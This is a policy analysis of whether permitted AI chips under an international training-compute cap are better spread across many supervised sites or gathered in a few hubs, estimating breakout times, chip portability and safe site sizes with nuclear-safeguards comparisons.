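# Spreading permitted AI chips across many supervised sites or gathering them in a few

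## What are the two arrangements, and what is each meant to prevent?

Developers train a large AI model by using software to adjust billions of numerical settings until the model's output fits a vast body of data. This takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, which developers run on AI chips, processors built for training and running models. The common unit of comparison is Nvidia's H100, which performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, close to 10^15. An H100-equivalent is any amount of hardware with the same computing power. One operation is a FLOP, and researchers measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP.

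A single H100 would take more than 3,000 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, so developers join thousands of chips into a cluster. The chips need links fast enough for all of them to work on one model at once, so putting them in the same building is not enough. In a small cluster, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, one or two layers of switches connect every chip to every other. Builders of large clusters group the chips into islands, with high bandwidth inside each island and less between them.

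A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model or hold in one place. Such a limit is the main provision of an early draft treaty co-written by Andrea Miotti, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight later proposals for controlling AI hardware. Four of them specify a ceiling for training runs, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOP). The lowest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every cognitive task. MIRI's researchers would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can yet predict that reliably before training, so they propose limiting the number of operations, which inspectors can count.

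Such a cap forbids one use of the chips, but the same hardware also runs finished models for ordinary customers. Koopmanschap and Barten, working from counts by the research group Epoch AI, put the world total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. In the MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) consider the harsher option of having governments scrap the chips and the factories. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild, and others could stop a breach much more easily. They keep the chips anyway, because they want people to go on using existing models and are optimistic that strong verification and political will can cover the added risk. The chips a country may keep using on such terms are its permitted stock, and somebody has to decide where to put them.

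### Breakout time

The danger in keeping the chips is called breakout, a term from nuclear arms control. A country that enriches uranium for power stations already has much of what it needs to enrich uranium for a bomb. Breakout time is how long the remaining steps would take. The limits that Iran accepted in 2015 aimed to keep it at least a year from a weapon, which would give other governments time to notice a breach and respond.

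For AI, breakout time runs from the decision to break the agreement to the completion of a prohibited model. If the chips start out separated, it has two main parts:

breakout time = reassembly time + F / (N × r)

Reassembly time is the time a country needs to turn separated chips into one working cluster. F is the total FLOP of the prohibited training run, N the number of chips in the cluster, and r the FLOP per second that each chip sustains. Failed runs and preparing data and code would add more time. An agreement can survive an open breach if breakout time is longer than other governments need to notice and stop the breach.

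The nuclear analogy fails in an important way. Unlike enriched uranium, which does not speed up further enrichment, a capable AI model helps researchers build the next one. A country that starts from a stronger permitted model will therefore finish sooner with the same chips.

A growing stock of chips also shortens the time a country needs to catch up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in which both countries stop advancing while their compute doubles every six months. At the start of the pause, the trailing country would need 12 months of secret work to catch the leader. Two years in, it would need 5.74 months. In the worked example, voluntary cooperation stops being supportable at month 18.9, when catch-up time falls below 6.89 months and the monitoring needed for deterrence costs more than cooperation is worth. These dates come from assumed payoffs and an illustrative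 scenario, so they are not forecasts. The model also treats compute as a national total, so it leaves out any delay from having chips spread across many sites, the delay that dispersal is meant to cause.

### Two ways to arrange the stock

Dispersal means splitting the permitted chips among many small, supervised sites that are far apart, usually under a site cap, which limits how many chips one site can hold. Consolidation means gathering the chips in a few large, monitored hubs.

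Dispersal is mainly a guard against open breach. A government that expels the inspectors from a thousand small sites has plenty of chips and no cluster, and it must collect and rewire them in full view before it can start a large run. (If the sites can train one model together over ordinary long-distance links, a technique known as distributed training, much of this protection disappears.)

Consolidation is mainly meant to prevent secret cheating. One form of cheating is diversion, the secret removal of chips from a declared site or from their declared use. Another is a forbidden training run on chips that everyone knows about. Inspectors can live at every site if there are only four hubs, but with a thousand sites they must rely mostly on instruments and visits.

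So dispersal makes breakout slower, and consolidation helps other governments notice it sooner and act on it faster. Scher and colleagues argue that consolidation limits even open breaches, because other governments can more easily watch and disable assets that sit together, and the prospect of this deters a government from trying. The disagreement therefore depends on a political judgement about whether anyone is able and willing to disable a hub on a great power's territory. If someone is, a hub that outsiders can switch off in the first week is safer than a scattered stock that takes months to reunite. Otherwise, the hub's owner has a working cluster on the first day.

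### Five choices that people run together

Talk of "centralizing compute" usually mixes five decisions, and a treaty could settle each of them separately.

Site size is the number of chips at one location, and distance is how far apart the locations are. Ten halls of 10,000 chips each have the same site size whether they share a campus or are in ten different provinces, but engineers could join the campus halls with short runs of fibre. To account for this, Scher and colleagues count chips as one cluster if they are located together, if the links between separate machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if someone has networked them to work on a job together.

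The host country is the country where the chips are located. A country could gather its own chips into three hubs at home, or several countries could place theirs with a neutral host. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States as of May 2025, according to a report from the Carnegie Endowment. A rule that consolidated chips within each country would not change that imbalance.

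Ownership means holding title to the chips and earning money from them, while custody means physical control. Cloud computing already separates both from use, since a customer can run work on chips that someone else owns in a building the customer has never visited. Supervision can range from an annual count of serial numbers to resident inspectors, cameras and a veto over each large job. Without supervision, a hub is an ordinary data center and small sites are proliferation, so both arrangements in this comparison assume that inspectors have access.

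### Who proposes what

The most detailed siting rule is Article V of the MIRI draft, "Chip Consolidation". Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a facility that the government has declared to the agreement's technical body, where the parties monitor it. Governments have 120 days to find, list and consolidate these clusters, and must then update the register at least every 90 days with locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. They must give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

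The draft bars parties from keeping chips in so many places that monitoring all of them becomes infeasible, and it lets the technical body order further consolidation. It also bars anyone from breaking up a cluster to bring the pieces below the threshold. But it sets no upper limit on the size of a site, so a country could lawfully put its whole stock in a single hall.

Under the rule, large data centers stay where they are, in private hands and under monitoring. Owners of smaller lots may have to send their chips to a bigger facility and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not think this is onerous, because cloud customers already work that way. They suggest eminent domain as a legal route in the United States. This is the government's power to take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation.

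Their main reason for centralizing chips is that inspectors cannot verify what chips are doing without access to them. Because current chips have weak security, they regard centralization as the only feasible option short of destroying the stock, though they expect that tamper-resistant chips could allow the requirement to be relaxed in some years. Chips in one place are also easier to disable by force if a government persists in a violation. A nearly identical commentary on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has "destroy" where the paper has "disable". As precedent, they cite the 1991 START I treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, which barred long-range missiles from sites that also launched space rockets. Inspectors made hundreds of visits under the treaty in its first few years.

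The threshold of 16 chips follows from the draft's training limits, under which governments would monitor runs above 10^22 FLOP and prohibit runs above 10^24. On realistic but optimistic settings, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, so a secret cluster just under the threshold would be poorly suited to a prohibited run. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would not affect hobbyists, although MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares that quantity with the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that clusters this small will be hard to find. They think data centers of 10,000 chips are probably easy to locate, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. They also allow for lowering the threshold to eight. MIRI has already had to revise the definition once. *Catching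 illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* records a new limit of 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory per cluster, which closes a loophole for training across several small clusters.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) give two general reasons to centralize chips. If fewer countries have enough chips to break an agreement, fewer governments have to join it for it to work. If each country has fewer facilities, fewer have to meet the necessary standard of monitoring and security. They stress that the benefit depends on where the chips are, not on who owns or uses them. They suggest early measures such as wider export controls, tax breaks for universities and small firms that place their chips in large data centers, and a requirement that large computing providers report where their AI data centers are. They also advise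 governments to keep AI data centers out of sensitive military sites, where inspection would be much harder.

Koopmanschap and Barten base their own control regime on consolidating chips, partly because an operator can cut power to every chip in a facility from one point. Of the eight proposals they compare, they mark only the MIRI draft as including chip consolidation. That count is slightly low because it leaves out Scher and Thiergart, but most of the proposals are mainly about what chips do, and much less about where they should be.

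Few people explicitly advocate dispersal, which mostly appears indirectly, as a cap on sites or clusters. Two of the eight proposals, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, both from 2025, include ceilings on processing speed of 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP per second (roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s). If inspectors applied the lower ceiling to each site, a country with more chips than that would have to spread them out. Limiting the links between groups of chips has a similar aim but doesn't require moving any hardware. The case for deliberate dispersal therefore rests more on its logic than on a detailed plan, and nobody has tested it as thoroughly as MIRI has tested Article V.

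### A stock of 100,000 chips

Suppose, for example, that a country may keep 100,000 H100-equivalents, that each chip sustains 10^15 FLOP per second, and that a prohibited model takes 10^26 FLOP. That is ten times the 10^25 FLOP that GPT-4 was the first model to pass, and a hundred times MIRI's ceiling. The table shows how long one site would need to complete the run alone, without any reassembly, and includes MIRI's ceiling for comparison.

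| Layout | Power per site | One site reaches 10^26 FLOP in | One site reaches 10^24 FLOP in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 site of 100,000 chips | 100 MW | 12 days | 2.8 hours |
| 10 sites of 10,000 | 10 MW | 116 days | 28 hours |
| 100 sites of 1,000 | 1 MW | 3.2 years | 12 days |
| 1,000 sites of 100 | 0.1 MW | 32 years | 116 days |

The assumed speed favors the violator. It matches MIRI's assumption that chips work on 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and spend half their time on useful arithmetic. The power figures are rounded from Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents, and they are probably low. Scher and Thiergart allow about 6 MW for 5,000 H100s, and SemiAnalysis gives 155 MW for clusters of 100,000.

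Scher and Thiergart want safeguards to make a violation several orders of magnitude harder, for instance by making a prohibited run take more than 100 times as long. In theory, splitting 100,000 chips at one site into 100 sites of 1,000 makes a run at any single site take 100 times as long. But a violator would collect chips from other sites rather than wait three years for one to finish, and it would not need all of them. Half the chips, once reunited, could complete the run in 23 days, and a tenth could complete it in 116. The last two columns therefore show what scattered chips can do if they stay where they are, and the protection comes from how long it takes to collect them.

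The figures also depend on how much computing a dangerous model requires. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that improved methods cut the FLOP needed for a given capability threefold each year. Four more years at that rate would reduce the 32 years in the bottom row to less than five months, which is one reason their draft restricts AI research along with hardware. A single hub of 100,000 chips, by contrast, could pass MIRI's ceiling in an afternoon, so preventing that under consolidation depends on inspectors who can see what the chips are doing in real time and stop them.

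The two layouts differ on four criteria. Inspection burden is the staff, equipment and access that inspectors need to keep every site under watch. Seizure and leakage are two ways of losing the chips. Small lots can slip away from poorly guarded sites, while a large hub is a more tempting target for its host government and for others. Reassembly time is how long it would take to bring dispersed chips back together, which could be days or many months depending on what has to move and how much of it has to be rebuilt. Usefulness is the value of the permitted work that the chips can still do in each layout. Governments that get little from their permitted chips have less reason to stay in the agreement.

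## How portable are AI chips compared with nuclear material and centrifuges?

How much time dispersal gains depends first on how hard the chips are to move. Most intuitions about this come from nuclear arms control, where inspectors guard nuclear material, such as uranium or plutonium, which a person can carry, and uranium enrichment plants, whose centrifuges fill a hall. AI chips are more like centrifuges than nuclear material, though they are much easier to move than centrifuges.

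### Uranium and plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites around the world, defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of U-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. These amounts allow for losses in manufacturing, so they are not critical masses. Eight kilograms of plutonium metal takes up about half a liter, and uranium metal enriched to 90% and containing 25 kg of U-235 takes up about a liter and a half.

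The quantity is larger for material that needs more processing. It is 75 kg of U-235 in low-enriched uranium, 10 tonnes of natural uranium, or 20 tonnes of thorium.

The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into finished bomb components. Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal would take 7 to 10 days, and pure compounds such as oxides one to three weeks. Spent reactor fuel would take one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. These estimates assume the state has already built and tested its conversion plants and made all the non-nuclear parts. They exclude transport and final assembly.

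Inspectors need to notice a diversion within a comparable time. In the 2001 edition of its safeguards glossary, the IAEA listed detection goals of one month for unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in irradiated form, and one year for low-enriched and natural uranium. It allowed more time in countries where it had concluded that nothing was undeclared. Even the one-month goal is longer than the estimated time to turn finished metal into bomb components, so a state that took the metal the day after an inspection could have the components weeks before the next one.

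### Centrifuges

A gas centrifuge separates uranium isotopes by spinning uranium gas at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. Operators connect centrifuges in cascades, so that each stage passes slightly richer gas to the next. Centrifuges have no fixed significant quantity, because the danger depends on how much enrichment they can do in the time available.

Engineers measure enrichment work in separative work units. Starting from natural uranium, producing one significant quantity of 90% enriched uranium takes about 5,400 units if the plant's waste contains 0.3% U-235. Iran's first centrifuge model, the IR-1, does a little under one unit a year, so about 6,000 of them could produce that quantity in a year. The length of an AI training run can be calculated the same way, by dividing the total computation by the combined speed of the chips.

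Moving a centrifuge cascade is delicate work. The crew must stop the rotors, clear out the gas and take apart the pipework, then restore each machine's vacuum and balance at the new site. These steps delay a move but don't prevent it. After the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran reinstalled centrifuges that it had put into storage.

### Ten thousand H100s

NVIDIA sells the H100 in an eight-chip server, the DGX H100, which weighs up to 130.45 kg and is about the size of a large suitcase. Ten thousand chips fill 1,250 of these servers. Together the servers weigh up to 163 tonnes and take up about 190 cubic meters. At 20 tonnes per truck, that is roughly eight truckloads by weight.

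The estimate is similar for other servers. Lenovo's *Mechanical specifications* lists a comparable machine at about 103 kg, and Lenovo lists a flatter model at about 90 kg, so servers holding 10,000 chips would weigh 129 or 113 tonnes. A boxed DGX H100 weighs 170.45 kg (NVIDIA, 2024), which brings the total with packaging to 213 tonnes. Moving 10,000 chips would therefore take six to eleven trucks, depending on the server and packaging.

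A violator in a hurry could leave most of that weight behind by taking only the boards that hold the chips. According to NVIDIA's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100*, a board with eight H100s and their heat sinks weighs 24 kg. Ten thousand chips on boards therefore weigh 30 tonnes, which fits on two trucks. The boards need a server's processors, power supplies and fans to run, so the violator would also need empty servers waiting at the destination.

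Smaller lots are even easier to move. A thousand H100s in complete servers weigh 16 tonnes and need one truck. Sixteen H100s, the threshold in the MIRI draft, are two servers that weigh 261 kg and would fit in a van. At the 2025 price given earlier, $500,000 for 16 chips, 10,000 would cost about $310 million. Dividing the price of the chips alone by the weight of the hardware gives about $1,900 per kilogram in servers and $10,000 per kilogram on boards.

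The servers survive transport well, and NVIDIA offers to help customers move them. To run again, each needs up to 10.2 kW of power and room air between 5°C and 30°C, so 1,250 of them can draw nearly 13 MW, not counting cooling. Training a large model also requires a fast network connecting them. NVIDIA (2023) advertises that its standard H100 cluster "deploys in weeks", but that is a vendor's claim about planned installations.

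### Liquid-cooled racks

Many newer chips come in racks that work as a single machine. The GB300 NVL72 holds 72 of NVIDIA's B300 chips in 18 trays, plus nine trays of switches that connect them. Lenovo, which sells a version, lists 29 kg for each chip tray, 17 kg for each switch tray and 185 kg for the empty cabinet. With two small management switches, these parts weigh about 880 kg, not counting the power shelves, cooling pipes and copper cabling.

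Complete racks weigh more. The previous model, the GB200 NVL72, has the same number of chips and trays and weighs 1.36 tonnes, according to TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like*. The newest, the Vera Rubin NVL72, weighs about 4,000 pounds (1.8 tonnes), according to *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown*, a trade blog post from Hashrate Index.

The same computing power has become easier to carry away, although each unit has become heavier. A 1.36-tonne rack of B300s weighs 19 kg per chip, against 16 kg for the older servers, but a B300 does 16-bit arithmetic 2.5 times as fast as an H100. The computing power of 10,000 H100s therefore fits in 4,000 B300s, or 56 racks, which weigh about 76 tonnes and take four truckloads instead of eight. The chip trays alone would weigh 29 tonnes, about the same as the bare H100 boards, and they include their own processors.

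Cooling is the larger obstacle. Each GB300 rack draws about 135 kW, and liquid carries away roughly 90% of the heat. Hoses connect the rack to a coolant distribution unit, which pumps at least 59 liters a minute through the rack if the coolant arrives at 25°C, or three times as much at 45°C.

Lenovo ships the racks without water and under pressurized nitrogen. In that state they tolerate temperatures from −40°C to 70°C, but with water inside, the lower limit is 5°C. A crew moving a working rack would therefore drain it first, then refill it, bleed out the air and check for leaks on arrival. For a service visit, Lenovo lists only a lift, an air compressor, a filling pump, two 30-liter tanks and a spill kit. Mistakes can be expensive, so NVIDIA (2025) includes leak detection in the GB200 system.

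These jobs slow a move less than the lack of a suitable building would. The destination needs a coolant loop and a very large power supply in a small space. GIGABYTE's *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* also specifies the quality of the building's cooling water. An air-cooled H100 server can restart in many more places. Hashrate Index reports that assembling a full rack now takes about two hours, down from two days, and that swapping a tray takes about five minutes. If those figures hold, most of the delay would come from preparing the site.

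The table sets the four cases side by side. The last two columns describe the same amount of computing power.

| | Bomb-grade metal | Centrifuge cascade | 10,000 H100s in servers | 56 GB300 racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount that matters | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of U-235 | About 6,000 IR-1 machines for a year | Enough for 10^26 FLOP in 116 days | Enough for 10^26 FLOP in 116 days |
| Mass | 8 to 28 kg | Varies widely by design | 163 tonnes | About 76 tonnes |
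| Volume | 0.5 to 1.5 liters | A hall of machines, each 2 meters tall or more | About 190 cubic meters | About 80 cubic meters |
| Price | No open market | No open market | About $1,900 per kg | Possibly millions of dollars per rack |
| What reveals it | Radiation, at close range | Power use and traces of uranium | Power use and heat, only while running | Power use and heat, only while running |
| What moving damages | Nothing | Rotors, seals and pipework | Little, if well packed | Coolant connections, or pipes if water freezes |
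| What it needs to work again | 7 to 10 days of conversion | Pipework, vacuum, uranium gas and steady power | 13 MW, cool air and a network | 7.6 MW, a coolant loop and a network |

### How many chips are a significant quantity?

The IAEA's significant quantity is the amount of nuclear material that corresponds to one bomb. The closest measure for chips is the MIRI threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, but that is the size at which owners must register a cluster. The equivalent of a significant quantity would be the number of chips that can train one prohibited model. That number depends on the training limit and on how long the violator can go unnoticed.

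Suppose again that each chip sustains 10^15 FLOP per second. To complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a year, a violator needs about 3,200 H100s, which weigh 52 tonnes in DGX servers. To complete it in 30 days, the violator needs about 39,000, which weigh 630 tonnes. A run at MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP needs only 32 chips for a year, which weigh about half a tonne and would fit in a van, or about 390 for 30 days. A lower cap therefore requires inspectors to detect much smaller shipments.

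The IAEA has left its quantities for plutonium and uranium unchanged since at least 2001, because the physics of a bomb does not change. A quantity for chips would need regular revision as methods improve. At the threefold yearly improvement mentioned earlier, the 3,200 chips would fall to about 1,100 after one year and 350 after two.

The timeliness goals can be adapted in the same way. The IAEA cautiously assumes that the violator has already prepared everything else. For chips, this would mean that a powered and wired hall is waiting, so the only remaining delay is the training run. With 10,000 stolen H100s, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 116 days, so a thorough check every three months could catch it before it finished. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes 28 hours, which is too short for any schedule of visits to catch, so inspectors would need cameras or seals that raise an alarm as soon as someone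 removes the chips.

### Where the nuclear analogy holds

In 2023 Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI wrote that the largest AI projects would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Researchers who study computing power, including Girish Sastry and Lennart Heim, have compared AI chips with enriched uranium because both are scarce inputs whose supply chains governments can monitor.

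The supply chain for chips is in one respect easier to control than the one for centrifuges. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and it builds about 60 of them a year, while Western, Chinese and Russian firms can all make centrifuge parts.

Chips are also easier to count than nuclear material. A plant that handles uranium as powder or liquid cannot measure its stock exactly, and the IAEA warns that a state could hide a theft within the measurement error. The agency's 2001 glossary set the chance of detection through material accounting at 90% for its high level and 20% for its low level. Inspectors can count chips one by one and use serial numbers to check that they are the same ones as last year. Serial numbers also guard against another trick the IAEA lists, in which a state borrows material from a second site while inspectors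 visit the first. They are less effective against dummy chips, so inspectors would have to read the numbers from the chips themselves and not from the boxes.

Scher and Thiergart propose a system much like nuclear accounting. Inspectors would establish a starting inventory from declarations and visits, or by monitoring the factories, and then use cameras to check that declared chips stay where they are. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret data centers, partly because distributed training could let several smaller sites train a model together.

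### Where it fails

Critics mostly object to the policy that comes with the comparison. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that nonproliferation is a poor model for AI because governments would struggle to keep powerful AI in a few hands, and trying would leave society more fragile.

The physical differences matter more for choosing sites. Chips emit no radiation, so a detector at a border or factory gate would not find them, and a switched-off server in a warehouse gives no sign of what it is. Bomb-grade material is kept in relatively few guarded places, whereas millions of AI chips are already in daily commercial use, so the parties to an agreement would first have to find them.

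Chips also become outdated much faster than plutonium-239 decays. The B300 outperformed the H100 by a factor of 2.5 within a few years, while plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years. Old chips are therefore less valuable to businesses, but they still concern inspectors because an H100 does as much arithmetic as it did when new and can contribute to a prohibited run until it breaks.

Inspectors can weigh, seal and remove the uranium that a centrifuge plant produces, and they may still be able to recover it after a breach. A training run, by contrast, produces a file, which the violator can copy to other machines once the run is complete. Seizing the chips then no longer undoes the breach, so inspectors have to act before the run ends.

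## How long would it take to reunite scattered chips into a training cluster?

A training run takes as long on chips that came from a hundred buildings as on chips that were always in one. Whatever time dispersal buys therefore comes from the work a violator must do before the run starts. That work has six steps:

1. take control of the sites and shut out the inspectors
2. disconnect and pack the servers
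3. ship them
4. ready a hall with enough power and cooling for all of them
5. install the racks and connect them with a fast network
6. test the cluster and replace whatever fails

At any one site the first three steps follow one another, but crews can work at many sites at once, and builders can ready the hall in the meantime. The violator therefore waits for whichever takes longer, collecting the chips (steps 1 to 3) or readying the hall. The earlier formula for breakout time becomes:

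breakout time = max(collection, hall) + installation + testing + F / (N × r)

As before, F is the run's total FLOP, N the number of chips and r the speed of each. Everything before the last term is reassembly time. The formula overstates the delay a little, because crews can install the first racks while the last trucks are still on the road.

### Collecting the chips

The best-known rushed move of a data center began in December 2022, when Elon Musk, who had recently bought Twitter, decided to empty its Sacramento server site. According to Business Insider, which draws on Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, his team used every available truck in the city and moved more than 700 racks in three days. Twitter's own staff moved the rest in January.

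Asia Business Daily's *Moving?* cites Isaacson's finding that the servers were unstable for two months after the rushed move. Musk called the shutdown "quite catastrophic" in a BBC interview, Fortune (2023) reported, because many of Twitter's functions turned out to depend on that one site. A violator would have less of this trouble, since it would have no users to serve while the chips were in transit. It would still have to deal with any servers damaged along the way.

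With four eight-chip servers per rack, 100,000 H100s fill 3,125 racks. One crew working at the Sacramento pace would clear them in about two weeks. If the chips are spread across 100 sites of 1,000, each site has about 31 racks, and a crew at every site could load them within a day. Driving time and the shortage of trucks would then add more delay than packing. Any estimate of the time needed to take control of the sites is mostly guesswork, because it depends on whether owners, staff and inspectors resist.

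Careful moves are about as quick once they start. In 2000 NERSC, a US government supercomputing center in California, moved its machines to a new building in Oakland. Its own account, NERSC (2000), describes more than a year of planning, months of construction and one week of moving and installation. In November 2015 the center moved its largest machine, Edison, from Oakland to Berkeley, which also took a week according to insideHPC's *Time-lapse Video* (2016). The center had a plan 21 months before that move (NERSC 2014), with power distribution and cooling pipes first, then the network, then the file systems and Edison itself.

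Edison had only 30 cabinets, according to Berkeley Lab, and a cluster of 100,000 H100s has about a hundred times as many racks. A violator could make up for that with more crews, if it has them. In its annual report for 2015, NERSC described running systems in two buildings with the same number of staff as one of its greatest challenges that year. A violator would need its engineers to take apart a hundred sites while fitting out a new one.

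### Readying the hall

Both supercomputer moves needed a week of transport and a year or more of preparation. A hall for 100,000 H100s has to supply 100 to 155 MW, so building one is the slowest step unless a suitable hall already exists.

The fastest build on record is Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 H100s that Musk's company xAI built in Memphis. In September 2024 Musk posted that the work had taken 122 days from start to finish. Neither he nor xAI answered questions from Fortune (2024). Nvidia, which helped build the cluster, gives the same figure in an announcement that IT-Online reprinted. Both are company claims, and neither company explained what it counted as the start.

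Two shortcuts made this speed possible. xAI moved into a dormant industrial building instead of constructing one, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*. It also drew much of its power from portable gas generators on the site, as Lockwood notes, so it did not have to wait for a full grid connection. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study of how long AI data centers take to get power, adds that xAI ran turbines before it had formal air permits, and treats the case as unrepresentative of commercial projects for that reason. It is a better guide to a government in open breach of a treaty, which would be unlikely to wait for an air permit.

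Ordinary projects take much longer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues used Epoch AI's data on 20 large American sites to measure the time from announcement or first construction work to the first working phase. The average was 13 months for sites that relied mainly on their own generators and 25 months for sites that relied on the grid. They use more cautious estimates of 18 and 30 months because queues for grid connections are growing and the database may favor unusually fast projects. They assume a 100 MW site takes another year to reach full power.

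OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had its first 147 MW running after 13 months. Averaged over both kinds of power supply, estimates for other countries range from 22 months in the United Arab Emirates to 42 in Germany. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports Epoch AI's range for the largest sites as just over a year to about 3.6 years.

A government could shorten these times by waiving permits and moving its project to the front of the grid queue. It would still need transformers and chillers, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues list equipment shortages among the main causes of delay. A violator that planned ahead would buy this equipment first, but large purchases with no declared purpose are a warning sign in themselves.

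A finished but empty building is an intermediate case. In its construction timelines, Epoch AI assumes 150 days from the completion of the roof to first operation, to cover the interior work, racks and network. It sets a later date if the cooling or power equipment has not arrived by then. The 150 days are assumed rather than measured, but they fall reasonably between xAI's claim and the commercial averages.

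### Installation and testing

Nvidia says training at Colossus began 19 days after the first rack arrived. This company claim does not show that all 100,000 chips were working by then. Two other cases suggest a slower pace. xAI says it took about 92 days to add the next 100,000 chips at Colossus. OpenAI's Abilene site received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025 and was running an estimated 100,000 of them by December. In both cases, crews may have been waiting for new chips or power, which would not delay a violator that already had its chips and a working data hall.

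Testing takes time because large clusters always contain faulty parts. Hoffman and Smith (2026), two Nvidia engineers, point out in their talk *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* that with more than 10,000 chips, a failure rate of 0.01% means a failure every day. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce ten failures a day. Chips shipped across the country in a hurry would probably fail more often, and engineers must also find the loose cables and mismatched software that come from combining servers from a hundred sites.

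### Three estimates for 100,000 chips

The table applies the formula to 100,000 H100-equivalents spread across 100 sites of 1,000 each. It assumes a prohibited run of 10^26 FLOP and, as before, a chip speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. All times are in days.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall at the start | Powered, cooled and empty | Finished building, no equipment | None |
| Collecting the chips | 10 | 30 | 60 |
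| Readying the hall | 0 | 110 | 490 |
| Longer of the two | 10 | 110 | 490 |
| Installation | 19 | 40 | 60 |
| Testing | 7 | 21 | 30 |
| Training | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Breakout time | 48 | 183 | 592 |

The low column uses Nvidia's 19 days. The middle column divides Epoch AI's 150 days between the hall and the installation. The high column does the same with the 18 months that Phillips-Robins and colleagues allow for a site with its own generators, and it generously assumes that the hall opens at full power. The results are about seven weeks, six months and a year and a half. They are only good enough for planning, because the division within each total is a judgement, as are the days for collection and testing.

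If the same chips sit in one hub and the government expels the inspectors, the first three terms of the formula are zero and the hub finishes the run in 12 days. Dispersal adds 36 days in the low case, 171 in the middle case and 580 in the high case. Nearly all of the difference between the columns comes from the hall.

The violator could also settle for fewer chips, since the second 50,000 save only about 12 days of training. If it were in a hurry, it would start with the sites nearest the hall and skip those whose chips would arrive too late to be worth the wait. A hall for half the chips also needs only half the power, which makes it easier to find or build. Spreading chips over a wide area therefore delays a violator by less than the time needed to fetch the most distant ones.

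### The largest site that is safe on its own

A violator can also leave the chips where they are and let one site run the whole job. In a time t, a site with n chips performs n × r × t FLOP. To keep it from finishing a run of F FLOP within t, the site must have fewer chips than:

largest safe site = F / (r × t)

With a margin of one year, or about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, this gives 3,200 chips for a limit of 10^26 FLOP and 32 chips for a limit of 10^24 FLOP. These match the significant quantities worked out earlier.

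One year is a natural margin because the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website requires a country to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. During that time the country must hand over its chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable, so a lawful withdrawal leaves it with nothing to reunite. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a shorter notice period of four months, which matches the fastest completed build of a large AI data center. Finke reasons that a country outside the agreement might acquire enough chips and start building, and that members should have time to stay ahead of it. Cooperation in Gan's model requires 6.9 months, which falls between the two.

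| Margin | Limit of 10^26 FLOP | Limit of 10^25 FLOP | Limit of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (Finke) | 9,500 chips | 950 | 95 |
| 6.9 months (Gan) | 5,500 chips | 550 | 55 |
| 12 months (If Anyone Builds It) | 3,200 chips | 320 | 32 |

The limit on training runs matters much more than the margin. With a limit of 10^26 and a one-year margin, a country could divide its 100,000 chips among 32 sites, each the size of a commercial data center. With a limit of 10^24, it would need more than 3,000 sites with four servers each. The 100 sites of 1,000 chips in the example are comfortably safe at the higher limit, but each could reach the lower limit alone in 12 days, so the violator would not need to move any chips.

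The assumed speed of the chips also changes the answer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes in a worked example that H100s reach only 30% of 10^15 FLOP per second. At that speed, if a 10^26 FLOP training run must take at least a year, the largest safe site has about 10,600 chips. At the H100's full theoretical speed on 8-bit numbers, just under 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second, the limit is about 1,600 chips. Cautious negotiators should use the smaller number, because a violator has a strong incentive to improve its software.

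Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could exempt some data centers from further monitoring because they have too few chips for a large training run. The formula shows where that threshold would be. They caution that distributed training could let several exempt sites work on one model.

A site cap also leaves the violator free to choose the faster route:

breakout time = the smaller of F / (n × r) and reassembly time + F / (N × r)

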